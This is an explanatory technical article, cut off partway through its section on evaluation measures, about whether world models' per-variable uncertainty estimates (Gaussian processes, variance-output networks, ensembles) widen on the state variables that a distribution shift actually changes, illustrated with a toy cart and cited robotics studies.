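# Does a world model's uncertainty point to the state variables that a distribution shift changes?

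## What is per-variable uncertainty, and how does a world model produce it?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. A robot can use one to predict the results of a plan before it moves, and an agent can practise inside one instead of on expensive hardware. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), describes the core idea as a function that takes a state and an action and returns an estimate of the next state and the reward.

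The state is a list of numbers, and each named number in it, such as a joint's velocity or an object's position, is a state variable. The cart-pole, a standard laboratory problem in which a motor must swing up and balance a pendulum hinged to a cart, has four state variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pendulum's angle and angular velocity). Many recent models instead use a latent state, a learned vector that represents the state but whose components have no assigned physical meaning. Either kind of model can take its output as its next input, producing a sequence of predictions called a rollout. Errors compound along a rollout because each step starts from the previous step's prediction, including its error.

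A world model is trained on data recorded under particular conditions and then used under others. An input shift, also called covariate shift, changes which inputs the model receives but not the rule that relates inputs to outcomes. A dynamics shift, which is a form of concept shift, changes that rule, so the same state and action lead to a different next state. If x is the state and action and y is the next state, an input shift changes p(x) and a dynamics shift changes p(y | x). *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) gives an example of each from a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. New lighting is an input shift because it changes the camera images but not the physics, while a slippery floor is a dynamics shift because the block keeps sliding after the pusher stops. In tests on *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for evaluating world models,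 even mild changes to the scene's appearance sharply reduced planning success for most models.

Many world models estimate an uncertainty for each variable they predict. The question is whether that uncertainty grows by the right amount for the variables that an unfamiliar condition affects and stays the same for the others.

A single alarm for the whole state would be useful, since Khan and Šiljak point out that a planner that detects a problem can replan, slow down or ask for help. But it wouldn't show which predictions to discount. If only a delivery robot's velocity forecast has become doubtful, its planner can leave a longer stopping distance and keep the charging schedule, and its operator can check the wheels before the thermometer. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) presents ACTUS, a method that detects a shift in how a robot's commands turn into motion, identifies the main component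 of the shift, and compensates for it.

### A cart with three variables

A toy system makes the mechanics easier to follow. A cart on a track has a position p, a velocity v and a battery temperature c. At each step an agent gives the cart a push u, and the state changes by these rules:

p' = p + 0.1v

v' = 0.9v + u

The prime marks the value one step later. The factor 0.9 represents friction, which removes a tenth of the speed at every step. The temperature c follows a separate rule that doesn't involve p, v or u. Starting from p = 0 and v = 1, a push of 0.2 gives p' = 0.10 and v' = 1.10, and a second push of the same size gives p = 0.21 and v = 1.19.

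A world model of the cart isn't given these rules and must estimate them from recorded steps. A well-calibrated model might predict v' as 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.06. That standard deviation is the width of the prediction, and the model outputs one for each of p', v' and c'.

A width can be large for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system. If the track is rough and jolts the cart unpredictably, no amount of data will make the prediction of v' exact. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, for instance because the records hold very few fast runs, and it should vanish in the limit of infinite data. The distinction matters for an unfamiliar condition because the model lacks knowledge of it, so the epistemic part should grow.

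### One Gaussian process per variable

The oldest construction still in use comes from *PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011), a method for learning to control physical systems from very few trials. Deisenroth and Rasmussen were concerned that a model that fits one curve through a few data points makes essentially arbitrary predictions away from those points, with full confidence. A Gaussian process avoids this by keeping a distribution over the curves that could have produced the data. PILCO fits a separate Gaussian process for each state variable. Each one takes the full state and the action as inputs and predicts the change in its variable over one step.

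The width comes out of a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

k(x, z) = α² exp( −½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ)² / ℓᵢ² )

Here α² is the variance of the unknown function before any data arrive, and each ℓᵢ is a length-scale: the distance along input i over which the function changes appreciably. For a new input x₀, the variance of the function's value is

α² − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

where k lists the similarities between x₀ and the training inputs, K holds the similarities of the training inputs to each other, and σ² is the noise variance. The formula starts from total ignorance, α², and subtracts whatever nearby data have taught the model.

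The simplest example has one training point, with α² = 1 and σ² = 0.01. If x₀ coincides with that point, the variance is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01, and the width is 0.10. The width rises to 0.80 when x₀ is one length-scale away and to 1.00 at three length-scales, where the training point has almost no effect.

The observed outcomes do not appear in this formula. They influence α, the length-scales and σ during fitting, but after that the width depends only on where the new input lies relative to the old ones. Each variable's process fits its own length-scales. On the cart, the process for c should fit a very long length-scale for v, since velocity never affects temperature. An unusual velocity then adds little distance for c, so c's width stays narrow, while v's width grows because its process has a short length-scale for the same input. So a Gaussian process can localise its uncertainty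 without any extra mechanism, provided that the fit has correctly found which inputs matter to which variable and that the unfamiliarity is visible in the inputs.

PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.modules.models.gp* implements the method with one independent Gaussian process per state variable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) found that a Gaussian-process method of this type performed slightly better than their own on the cart-pole but required too much computation to run on anything larger. They add that the usual kernels assume smooth motion, which suits a pendulum but not a robot that makes and breaks contact with objects.

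### A network with two outputs per variable

An ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error returns one number per variable and no width. The standard remedy gives it a second output. For each variable the network returns a mean μ and a variance σ², both of which depend on the input, and training treats the observed value y as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, state the loss for one observation, the negative log-likelihood, as

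½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

The first term penalizes a large variance, and the second penalizes an error that is large relative to the variance. If the network misses v' by 0.2, the loss, leaving out the constant, is −0.30 at a width of 0.1 and −0.79 at a width of 0.4. It reaches its minimum of −1.11 when the width is 0.2, the same size as the error. Over many similar inputs, the same balance pushes the variance output towards their average squared error, so the network learns to return wide predictions on rough track and narrow ones on smooth track without roughness labels.

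When a model predicts several variables, it is usually trained on the sum of one such loss per variable. This amounts to predicting a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, which has each variable's variance on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The model therefore outputs separate widths for v' and c', each fitted to the errors of its own variable.

The variance a model learns depends heavily on the form of the loss. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a robot model whose optimal variance was zero, and traced this variance collapse to a detail of the code.

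Even with the correct loss, the variance output captures only the aleatoric part, and training shapes it only at the training inputs. Chua and colleagues stress that its value at unfamiliar inputs is arbitrary, and that in practice it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded there, so they put bounds on it. The variance might well grow when the cart meets something new, but the loss doesn't require it to.

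### An ensemble of such networks

Chua and colleagues estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty by training several networks on the same task and measuring how far their predictions differ. Their method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), uses five networks. Each starts from different random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn from the records with replacement. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful, because they were all fitted to similar records there, but their predictions can differ far from the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that different starting weights and a different order of the data were enough, and that bootstrap sampling made their results worse, possibly because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

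They combine the members as an equal mixture of Gaussians. With M members, where member m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

(1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄²

which rearranges into

(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The left-hand sum is the mean of the members' variances and serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is the variance of the members' means, the ensemble disagreement, and it serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that three members predict the cart's next velocity after the push from v = 1:

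| Member | Mean for v' | Variance for v' |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.0020 |

The members' predicted variances average 0.0016. Their predicted means are 1.04, 1.10 and 1.16, which average 1.10 and have a variance of (0.0036 + 0 + 0.0036)/3 = 0.0024. The total variance is 0.0040, a standard deviation of about 0.063, and 60% of it comes from disagreement between the members' means. More data at this speed should shrink the 0.0024 but would leave the 0.0016 unchanged if the members have estimated the noise correctly.

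The ensemble repeats this calculation for each variable. If all three members predict 25.0 degrees for c', their disagreement about c' is zero, however much they disagree about v'. Uncertainty can therefore be high for one variable and zero for another. It points to the variable that a shift changes only if the members disagree about that variable, which depends on how independent they are.

In recent robot models, the ensemble members are often not very independent. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) follows the scheme above, using a learned variance for the aleatoric part and the variance across ensemble members for the epistemic part. It uses the result to keep a controller from relying on unreliable predictions. But *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which examined a released model for the four-legged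 ANYmal D robot, found that its five "members" are output heads on one shared trunk. Any two share 89% of their parameters, and all five take the same recurrent state as input. Such heads can disagree only about information in that shared state, so if the trunk has discarded the evidence of a change, they cannot disagree about it.

### What one number leaves out

Having produced a width for every variable, most methods throw the detail away. The habit comes largely from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn to act from a fixed set of records and cannot gather more. An agent that practises inside a world model tends to find the places where the model is wrong in its favour. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the predicted reward:

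penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖

Σᵢ is the diagonal matrix of widths from ensemble member i. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The method uses the largest norm among the members as a cautious estimate, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee but report that it is accurate enough to work.

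Put the cart's widths on a common scale and consider three situations:

| Width of p' | Width of v' | Width of c' | Mean | Maximum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.52 |

Taking the mean, maximum or norm of the three variables' uncertainties gives the same number whether the model is uncertain about the velocity or equally uncertain about the battery. The norm can also be the same for high uncertainty about one variable and slight uncertainty about all three. Later processing can't recover these differences from the single number. Without a common scale, the result would also depend on the units, so uncertainty about a temperature in degrees could outweigh uncertainty about a position in metres.

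The widths have to be combined into one number because the penalty applies to the reward, which is a single number. But the theory behind MOPO does not weigh all variables equally. Its bound depends on how much the model's error changes the expected value of the next state, and an error in a variable that doesn't affect future reward doesn't change that value. If the cart is rewarded for reaching a target and the battery never matters, the ideal penalty would ignore c, but the norm gives a width on c the same weight as a width on v.

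In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six of the many other reductions. They trained ensembles on records from one set of controllers, tested them on records from others, and measured how well each penalty ranked the model's true error. A rank correlation of 1 is a perfect ordering, and 0 is no relation. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots.

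| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest norm of a member's variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Largest distance between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation of the whole mixture | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the whole mixture | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The mixture formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues does best, though only by a small margin over its nearest rivals. On rollouts from controllers that had learned to exploit the model, its standard deviation still scored 0.79 on Hopper but only 0.61 on HalfCheetah. These scores are respectable for a penalty, but they reveal little about whether the uncertainty falls on the right variables, because Lu and colleagues compared one uncertainty value per prediction with one error per prediction, the squared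 error averaged over all variables. An ensemble could assign its uncertainty to the wrong joint every time and score just as well. The physics also stayed the same between training and test, so the comparison tests input shift but not dynamics shift.

This reduction is still common. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains five heads, each with a mean and a variance, and cuts a rollout short when the spread of the means exceeds a fixed threshold. Khan and Šiljak list other uses of ensemble disagreement, including a bonus that rewards an agent for exploring what the model has not learned and a filter that blocks unsafe actions. Each of these uses turns the uncertainty into one decision about a whole step or rollout.

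### Variables that err together

A diagonal covariance keeps one width per variable and treats the errors of different variables as unrelated once the state and action are known, though they often are related. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption and give the example of an angle that a model stores as a sine and a cosine. If the model predicts 45 degrees, both values are 0.707. If the true angle is 50 degrees, the predicted sine is too low by 0.06 and the predicted cosine is too high by about as much. A diagonal model with a width of 0.06 on each assigns the same likelihood to both values being 0.06 higher than predicted, although no angle has that sine and cosine.

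In the cart example, treating the errors in p' and v' as independent makes a forecast's uncertainty too narrow, even when each variable's width is correct. Suppose that the speed sensor is off by an unknown amount with standard deviation e, and that the model is otherwise perfect. The error enters p' as 0.1e and v' as 0.9e, always with the same sign. A planner that wants the position one step later computes p' + 0.1v', where the two errors add up to 0.19e. If it treats them as independent, it combines 0.1e and 0.09e as the square root of the sum of squares and gets 0.135e, which is 29% too narrow. The widths also do not show an operator that a single faulty sensor makes both p' and v' uncertain.

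Over a rollout, both methods recover some of the missing correlations between the variables' errors. PILCO treats the variables as independent only when the input is known exactly. When the input is uncertain, it computes how the errors of each pair of variables vary together, so the PyTorch version returns a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one. PETS gets a similar effect by simulation. It starts 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and sends each one forward through a member of the ensemble, sampling the outcome at each step. A particle that draws a high velocity also travels further, so the errors in p and v become correlated across the particles. If each particle stays with one member throughout, the particles' spread also separates into the two parts of the variance formula. The spread among particles of the same member is aleatoric, and the spread among the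 members' averages is epistemic.

An autoregressive model builds the dependence into the single step. It predicts the variables one after another and gives each prediction the values already drawn for the ones before:

p(s' | s, a) = p(s'₁ | s, a) · p(s'₂ | s'₁, s, a) · p(s'₃ | s'₁, s'₂, s, a) · …

Because the sine is sampled first, the network for the cosine can return a value consistent with it. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline reinforcement learning datasets, Benechehab and colleagues got better performance from one well-calibrated model of this kind than from an ensemble.

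The widths from such a model can mislead when used to locate a change, though, because each variable's width is conditional on the variables earlier in the order. With the faulty speed sensor, a draw of p' reveals the true velocity, since p' − p = 0.1v. The network for v' can then return a width of almost zero, although v' on its own is uncertain by 0.9e. If the order is reversed, p' gets the near-zero width instead. Widths mean the same thing for every variable only when they are measured as each variable's spread across many complete sampled next states.

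## Which state variables should become uncertain when the world changes?

In a simulator, we can find which variables a model should become uncertain about by putting the familiar world and the changed world in the same observed state, applying the same action to both, and comparing the next states. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) describes this comparison. For a cart-pole task, it averages the squared differences into one score, but the comparison also works one variable at a time.

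A shift touches a variable if it changes the variable's own transition rule or the sensor that measures it. A downstream variable keeps its rule, but its predictions pick up error from a touched variable over later steps. Every other variable is unaffected, and its predictions stay as accurate as before. Ideally, a model's widths would grow at once on the touched variables, grow on the downstream variables as the error reaches them, and stay the same on the rest.

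Some theory supports the expectation that most variables will be unaffected. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) treats a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which sets one variable from its direct causes and some noise. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The paper's sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms.

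### New friction on the cart

Suppose that the cart's track becomes stickier, so that the velocity coefficient drops from 0.9 to 0.7. The cart starts at p = 0 and v = 1 and gets no push. The model has learned the old rules perfectly and still applies them:

| Step | Predicted v | True v | Error in v | Predicted p | True p | Error in p | Error in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
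| 2 | 0.810 | 0.490 | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.343 | 0.386 | 0.271 | 0.219 | 0.052 | 0 |

The change in friction directly affects only the velocity, so only v should become more uncertain in a one-step prediction. The position rule p' = p + 0.1v still holds, but in a three-step prediction the model applies it to predicted velocities that are too high, so p should also become more uncertain, though by much less than v. The battery temperature is unaffected.

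Over a longer rollout, the position error is larger than the velocity error from step 10 onwards. The velocity error peaks at 0.422 on step 5 and then shrinks, because both the predicted and the real cart are slowing to a stop. The position error keeps growing towards 0.667, because the predicted cart stops at 1.0 and the real one at 0.333. Choosing the variable with the largest error in a long rollout would therefore wrongly pick position, whose rule never changed.

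If the model instead receives the real state after every step and predicts only one step ahead, the position error is zero because the input already contains the correct velocity. Short predictions from real states therefore distinguish the variables that the shift changes directly from those it affects only through other variables, while long rollouts produce errors in both.

Which variables should become uncertain also depends on the state. The one-step velocity error is 0.2 times the cart's speed, so a stationary cart has no error, and its velocity prediction need not widen however sticky the track has become.

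### A faulty elbow and stronger gravity

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, altered simulated robots mid-run and looked at which predictions went wrong. They used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its controller inside it. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At every step, it predicted the next 16 steps, with the controller choosing the imagined actions. Once those steps had passed, they averaged the absolute difference between prediction and observation over the 16 steps.

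In one task, a robot arm picks up a ball, carries it to a target and holds it there. At step 480, Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow, so the joint turned further for the same command. The largest discrepancy appeared in the elbow's rotational velocity. The position of the arm's root and the rotational velocity of the wrist changed little or not at all, although the faulty elbow moves the wrist. The other discrepancies arose because the lower arm began to oscillate around the target, which made the ball bounce in the hand. The bouncing showed somewhat in the ball's horizontal velocity and very clearly in the fingertip sensors.

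The error averaged over all variables rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had peaked at about 1.5 early in the same run, when the arm was picking up the ball normally. An alarm set high enough not to go off during the grasp would have missed the fault. Domberg and Schildbach report that some of their other changes were indistinguishable from noise in the average error but often still showed in individual variables.

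In their second task, a two-legged walker, they increased gravity by 50% at step 500. The walker dropped to its knees and kept tripping as it tried to get up. Predictions missed the heights of the torso and the left leg, among other variables, while the horizontal position of the right foot showed no notable change. Domberg and Schildbach conclude that global changes tend to cause small errors in many variables, while local ones cause larger errors in the variables directly connected to the change.

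They also hit a flying 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. In a simulated version of the blow, the predictions for most variables went wrong together and soon recovered. The real quadcopter had one permanent mismatch, in its vertical velocity, probably because it climbed more slowly than the simulated one. The move from simulator to reality had changed one rule, which made vertical velocity a touched variable that nobody had planned, and the error in its predictions pointed to the change.

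All of these are prediction errors measured afterwards, so they indicate where a model's uncertainty should grow, but not whether it would grow there. The evidence is also limited to a few plotted runs, each showing only some of the variables. And because the controller chose the imagined actions, some of the error may come from the real robot receiving different commands from the imagined one.

### Why a width can miss the change

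A world model computes the width σᵢ(x) of each variable i from its input x. After training, the function σᵢ is fixed, so the same x always gives the same width. A model without memory takes only the current state and action as input. If the cart is at p = 0 and v = 1 with no push, the model must therefore give the same width for v' before and after the friction changes. If that width was 0.06, it is still 0.06 on the sticky track, where the error is 0.2, more than three times the width.

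An ensemble has the same limit, because each member is also a fixed function of x. If the input doesn't change, neither do the members' predictions or the disagreement between them. Khan and Šiljak measured this by shoving the block in their simulated pushing task and comparing each run with an identical run without the shove. When the shove had moved the block but had not yet entered the model's input, the error in the block's predicted position was 11.2 times its usual size, while the ensemble disagreement was 1.00 times its usual size. A planner that predicts a long rollout from a single camera frame is always in this situation, because the model receives no information about what happens after that frame.

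The argument applies to any statistic computed from inputs alone. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) trained a credit-scoring model on loans from 2008 and monitored it on loans from the next ten years. The four monitoring statistics used only the applicants' data and the model's predictions, and one measured how uncertain the predictions were. Solozobov then flipped the recorded outcomes of 3% to 25% of the loans without changing the applicants' data. None of the four statistics changed at all in any year. The set-up guarantees this result, and Solozobov presents it as a check that the experiment matches the theory.

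Unlike a loan's outcome, which never becomes part of the next applicant's data, the cart's next velocity becomes part of the model's next input. This helps, because a dynamics shift can then reach the input indirectly, by moving the system somewhere unfamiliar. Whether that happens depends on the direction of the shift. Under a steady push of 0.2, the cart normally settles at a speed of 2. On the sticky track it settles at 0.67, a speed that the training records cover well, so the widths need not grow. If friction fell instead and the coefficient rose to 0.98, the cart would head for a speed of 10, the model's input would become unfamiliar, and the widths could grow.

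But uncertainty might also grow on variables that the shift doesn't change. If each variable has its own Gaussian process, an unfamiliar speed widens the prediction for every variable whose process depends on speed, including position, even though the rule for position still holds. The width reflects which inputs are unfamiliar and which variables depend on them, and these need not be the variables whose rules have changed.

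### What different changes leave in the input

So there are two ways for a width to respond: the shift moves the input somewhere unfamiliar, or the model takes recent history as input and the history contains evidence of the shift. Khan and Šiljak sort their own test conditions by what the inputs can reveal, and the same can be done for the cart:

| Change | Does the current state and action reveal it? | Could recent history reveal it? |
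|---|---|---|
| Unusually strong push by the agent | Yes, in the action | Yes |
| Speed sensor gives an impossible reading | Yes | Yes |
| Speed sensor reads slightly too high | No, the reading looks ordinary | Yes, the position changes too slowly for the reported speed |
| New object that the state describes | Yes | Yes |
| New object that no state variable describes | No | Only after it affects the cart |
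| New friction | Only if the cart reaches an unfamiliar speed | Yes, once the cart moves |
| Unseen push from outside | Not before it happens; later only through an unusual position or speed | Only after it happens |
| Weakened motor that the agent isn't using | No | No |

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensory anomalies, which change the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics, from semantic anomalies, such as a change in gravity, which change the dynamics. Sensor faults are sensory anomalies, and they can be hard to detect even though they alter the input directly. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dust on a camera lens causes a systematic error instead of random misreadings, which can look quite normal from one step to the next.

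For example, suppose the cart's speed sensor starts to read 0.3 too high while the cart coasts from v = 1 on the original track. At the first faulty reading, the model has predicted 0.90 and the sensor reports 1.20, so the whole error of 0.3 is in speed, the touched variable. At the next step, the model takes the faulty 1.20 as its input. It predicts a speed reading of 1.08 and gets 1.11, an error of 0.03. It also predicts that the position will advance by 0.12 when it really advances by 0.09, which is another error of 0.03. The speed error is now a tenth of its original size and no larger than the error in position, which is measured correctly. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) calls this spreading the smearing-out effect, and it makes a faulty sensor harder to find from prediction errors.

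The effect of a new object depends on what the state contains. If the state includes a camera image, an unfamiliar object changes the input as soon as it comes into view. If the state contains only p, v and c, a box on the track has no effect on them until the cart hits it. Boult and colleagues give the example of an invisible pendulum that hangs above the cart-pole and sometimes strikes the pole. They call a novelty imperceptible when it leaves the observations looking normal, and note that the agent cannot directly react to it.

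### What memory adds

A model that takes the last few steps as input can find evidence of a change in friction. If the last two speeds were 1.0 and 0.7 with no push in between, the coefficient must be about 0.7. But the model also has to use that evidence. Khan and Šiljak's model received three frames of history, and its disagreement still fell when the floor became slippery. They attribute this to the training data, which contained only one level of friction and so gave the model no reason to learn how motion reveals it.

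A model trained under varied conditions can use recent history to locate a fault. In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) trained a model of a crane in simulation, with motor strengths drawn at random from 50% to 150% of normal. One network takes the last 64 steps of states and actions and estimates the crane's hidden properties, including motor strength. The world model combines this estimate with the same history to predict the next state, with a mean and a width for each variable. The researchers then slowed one of a real crane's three motors to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The estimates settled about 80 steps, or four seconds, after the fault began. They pointed to the right motor in 88% of cases when the system used only cameras and in 93% with motion capture. They were less accurate at 25% and 0%, which lie outside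 the training range. These results are for the estimated motor strength, which is a separate output from the widths.

The correct width also depends on the model's memory. Just after a motor weakens, the model has little evidence about its new strength, so the variables that the motor drives should become uncertain. Once the model has inferred the new strength from its history, it can predict accurately again, and the widths should shrink. An evaluation that measured the widths only after this point would find no widening, even if the model's uncertainty were correct throughout.

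A memoryless model with the same varied training, by contrast, can't tell which friction applies, so friction acts like random noise in its data. If the coefficient varied evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 during training, that would add a standard deviation of 0.058 to the prediction of v' whenever v = 1. This extra uncertainty is correct on average across tracks, but it is the same on a sticky track as on a smooth one, so it can't indicate a change.

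Some changes leave no evidence even in a complete history. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call a change dormant when the current controller never uses the altered mechanism. Suppose that the cart's motor loses half its force while the cart is coasting. The motor isn't pushing, so the recorded states are the same as those of a healthy cart. Nguyen and Huynh show that no statistic of such a record can distinguish a dormant change from no change, however long the record is. Narrow widths are correct as long as the cart coasts. But if a planner considers a push of 0.2, the model will overpredict the next velocity by 0.1 and its width will still be narrow. Their method looks for such faults with short test manoeuvres that deliberately use each motor.

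### When the right answer is not local

Becoming uncertain about many state variables is a mistake only if the shift affects just a few of them. Gravity acts on every part of a walking robot, so a model would be right to become uncertain about most of the walker's variables after Domberg and Schildbach's change to gravity. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is a limited guide to which variables should become uncertain, because one physical constant may appear in the rules of many variables.

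A shift can change how the state variables behave without affecting the robot's performance, so measuring performance can't replace checking the variables. In their cart-pole task, Boult and colleagues found that a near-optimal controller that assumed the wrong gravity kept the pole up just as well over a wide range of gravity values. The shift changed how the pole moved but not the reward.

Controllers cause a different problem, because they react to a fault and spread its effects to other variables. Suppose a speed controller holds the cart at v = 1, which takes a steady push of 0.1 on the original track. On the sticky track, it raises the push to 0.3 and the speed returns to 1. A person watching the speedometer would notice nothing, but the model would still be wrong, since it expects a push of 0.3 at this speed to give v' = 1.2. The action is also an input to the model, so if that combination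 of speed and push is unfamiliar, the velocity's width can grow even without memory. But if pushing harder also warmed the battery, c would change too, although friction has no direct effect on the battery.

In the acetone plant simulated in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), the pressure in the distillation column changed by at most 0.011 bar when the cooling water became 3 degrees warmer, because the controller opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%. Weaker cooling would normally disturb the pressure, but nearly all of the visible change was in the valve. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) makes the general point that feedback reduces the effect of a fault and so makes it harder to detect. The robot arm's controller had the opposite effect. When it tried to hold the ball in place with an oversensitive elbow, it shook the ball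 and set off the fingertip sensors.

Finally, which variables a shift changes depends on how we describe the system. Suppose an arm has two one-metre links, the first lying along the horizontal axis and the second bent up by 45 degrees at the elbow. If a fault moves the elbow to 55 degrees, a description in joint angles has one error, of 10 degrees at the elbow, while a description in hand coordinates has two, of 13 centimetres horizontally and 11 centimetres vertically. Both descriptions are valid, and hand coordinates may be simpler for a sideways gust that pushes on the hand. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* makes the same point about probability distributions. A change in one mechanism alters one factor of the distribution if the factors follow the causal structure, but it can alter many or all of them otherwise.

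Whether a variable counts as touched or downstream can even depend on the order in which the simulator updates the variables. The toy cart's position p is updated from the old velocity, so new friction takes two steps to affect it. If the simulator updated the velocity first and used the result, p' = p + 0.1v', the position error would be 0.02 on the first step. Friction would then be part of the position's one-step rule, and p would count as touched.

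## How can calibrated and localised widening be tested?

The list of touched variables depends on details such as the simulator's update order, so a tester should write it down before looking at any widths. Otherwise, the tester could see a model widen on position and then decide that position counted as downstream. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* similarly guarded against hindsight by recording the rules for judging each result, with a time stamp, before producing the data. It withdrew the claim that one rule had come first after that rule turned out to have been recorded 2.9 hours after its runs.

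### Running the test

With a simulator, the test has seven steps:

1. Train the model in one condition, and keep some familiar runs out of training.
2. Choose one factor, such as friction, and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the simulator twice from the same starting state with the same actions, once with the change and once without.
4. Record the model's error and width in both runs, for every variable and every horizon (the number of steps ahead).
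5. Repeat from many starting states, with milder and stronger versions of the change.
6. Repeat with a factor that touches a different variable.
7. Repeat with a change that alters what the model sees but not how the system moves.

Holding out runs in step 1 matters most for long forecasts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found that the ratio of error to width at 100 steps ahead was about a third lower on training episodes than on new ones. It found no clear difference at one step ahead.

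The pairs in step 3 need recorded actions, because a live controller would react to the change and send different commands. Khan and Šiljak ran 200 pairs for each change to their pushing task and introduced the change partway through. The two runs should be identical until then, and theirs agreed to within 0.001 on both prediction error and ensemble disagreement. Afterwards, the runs drift into different states, which can by itself affect the widths, so they also compared runs in which the block had moved equally far.

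Checking the unchanged runs can also expose mistakes in the test. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* reports that the published evaluation code for its robot model supplied each action one step late, which raised the one-step error by 55%. This delay acts like an unintended dynamics shift and inflates the baseline for every later comparison. Khan and Šiljak found that the original code for the pushing task attached its friction setting to the wrong part of the simulation, so the pusher and the block touched without friction in all the training data, regardless of the setting.

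The errors from step 4 should be checked first, because there is no reason to expect the widths to grow if a change doesn't make predictions worse. When Khan and Šiljak made the pusher's arm sluggish, neither the error nor the disagreement responded, so that condition wasn't evidence for or against the model. Recording the number of steps since the change also helps, because the widths of a model with memory may grow and then shrink again.

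Step 5 tests whether widths grow by the right amount. Suppose that ordinary randomness gives the cart's velocity prediction an error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the cart is coasting at v = 1. Stickier track adds a fixed error on top. The right width is then the root mean square of the total error, which combines the two parts as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Velocity coefficient | Added error in v' | Right width for v' | Growth over the usual width |
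|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (training) | 0 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.112 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.158 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.206 | 4.1 |

A tester who used only the stickiest track could not distinguish a model that follows this curve from one whose width jumps to 0.2 at the slightest change. The second model could still be used to detect a change, but a planner relying on it would keep the same wide margin on a slightly worn track as on a very sticky one.

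Step 6 detects a model that always becomes uncertain about the same variable. If the cart's velocity width grows whenever anything is unfamiliar, the model will look perfectly localised in a friction test. But the velocity width would also grow after a fault in the battery's cooling, which affects only c, and this would show that it wasn't responding specifically to friction.

The control in step 7 detects widths that respond to appearance. When Khan and Šiljak changed only the lighting in their task, ensemble disagreement rose by 13%, more than for any physical change they tried. A model that receives only p, v and c has no lighting input, so a tester can instead start the cart at a position far outside the training records, since neither the velocity rule nor the temperature rule involves position. This works as a control only if the recorded errors stay at their usual size, because a neural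 network may well predict badly at an unfamiliar position even though the true rules don't depend on it.

### The measures

Let eᵢ be the error in variable i and σᵢ its width, and suppose that the test has produced N forecasts of that variable at one horizon. Coverage is the share of true values that fall within k widths of the prediction:

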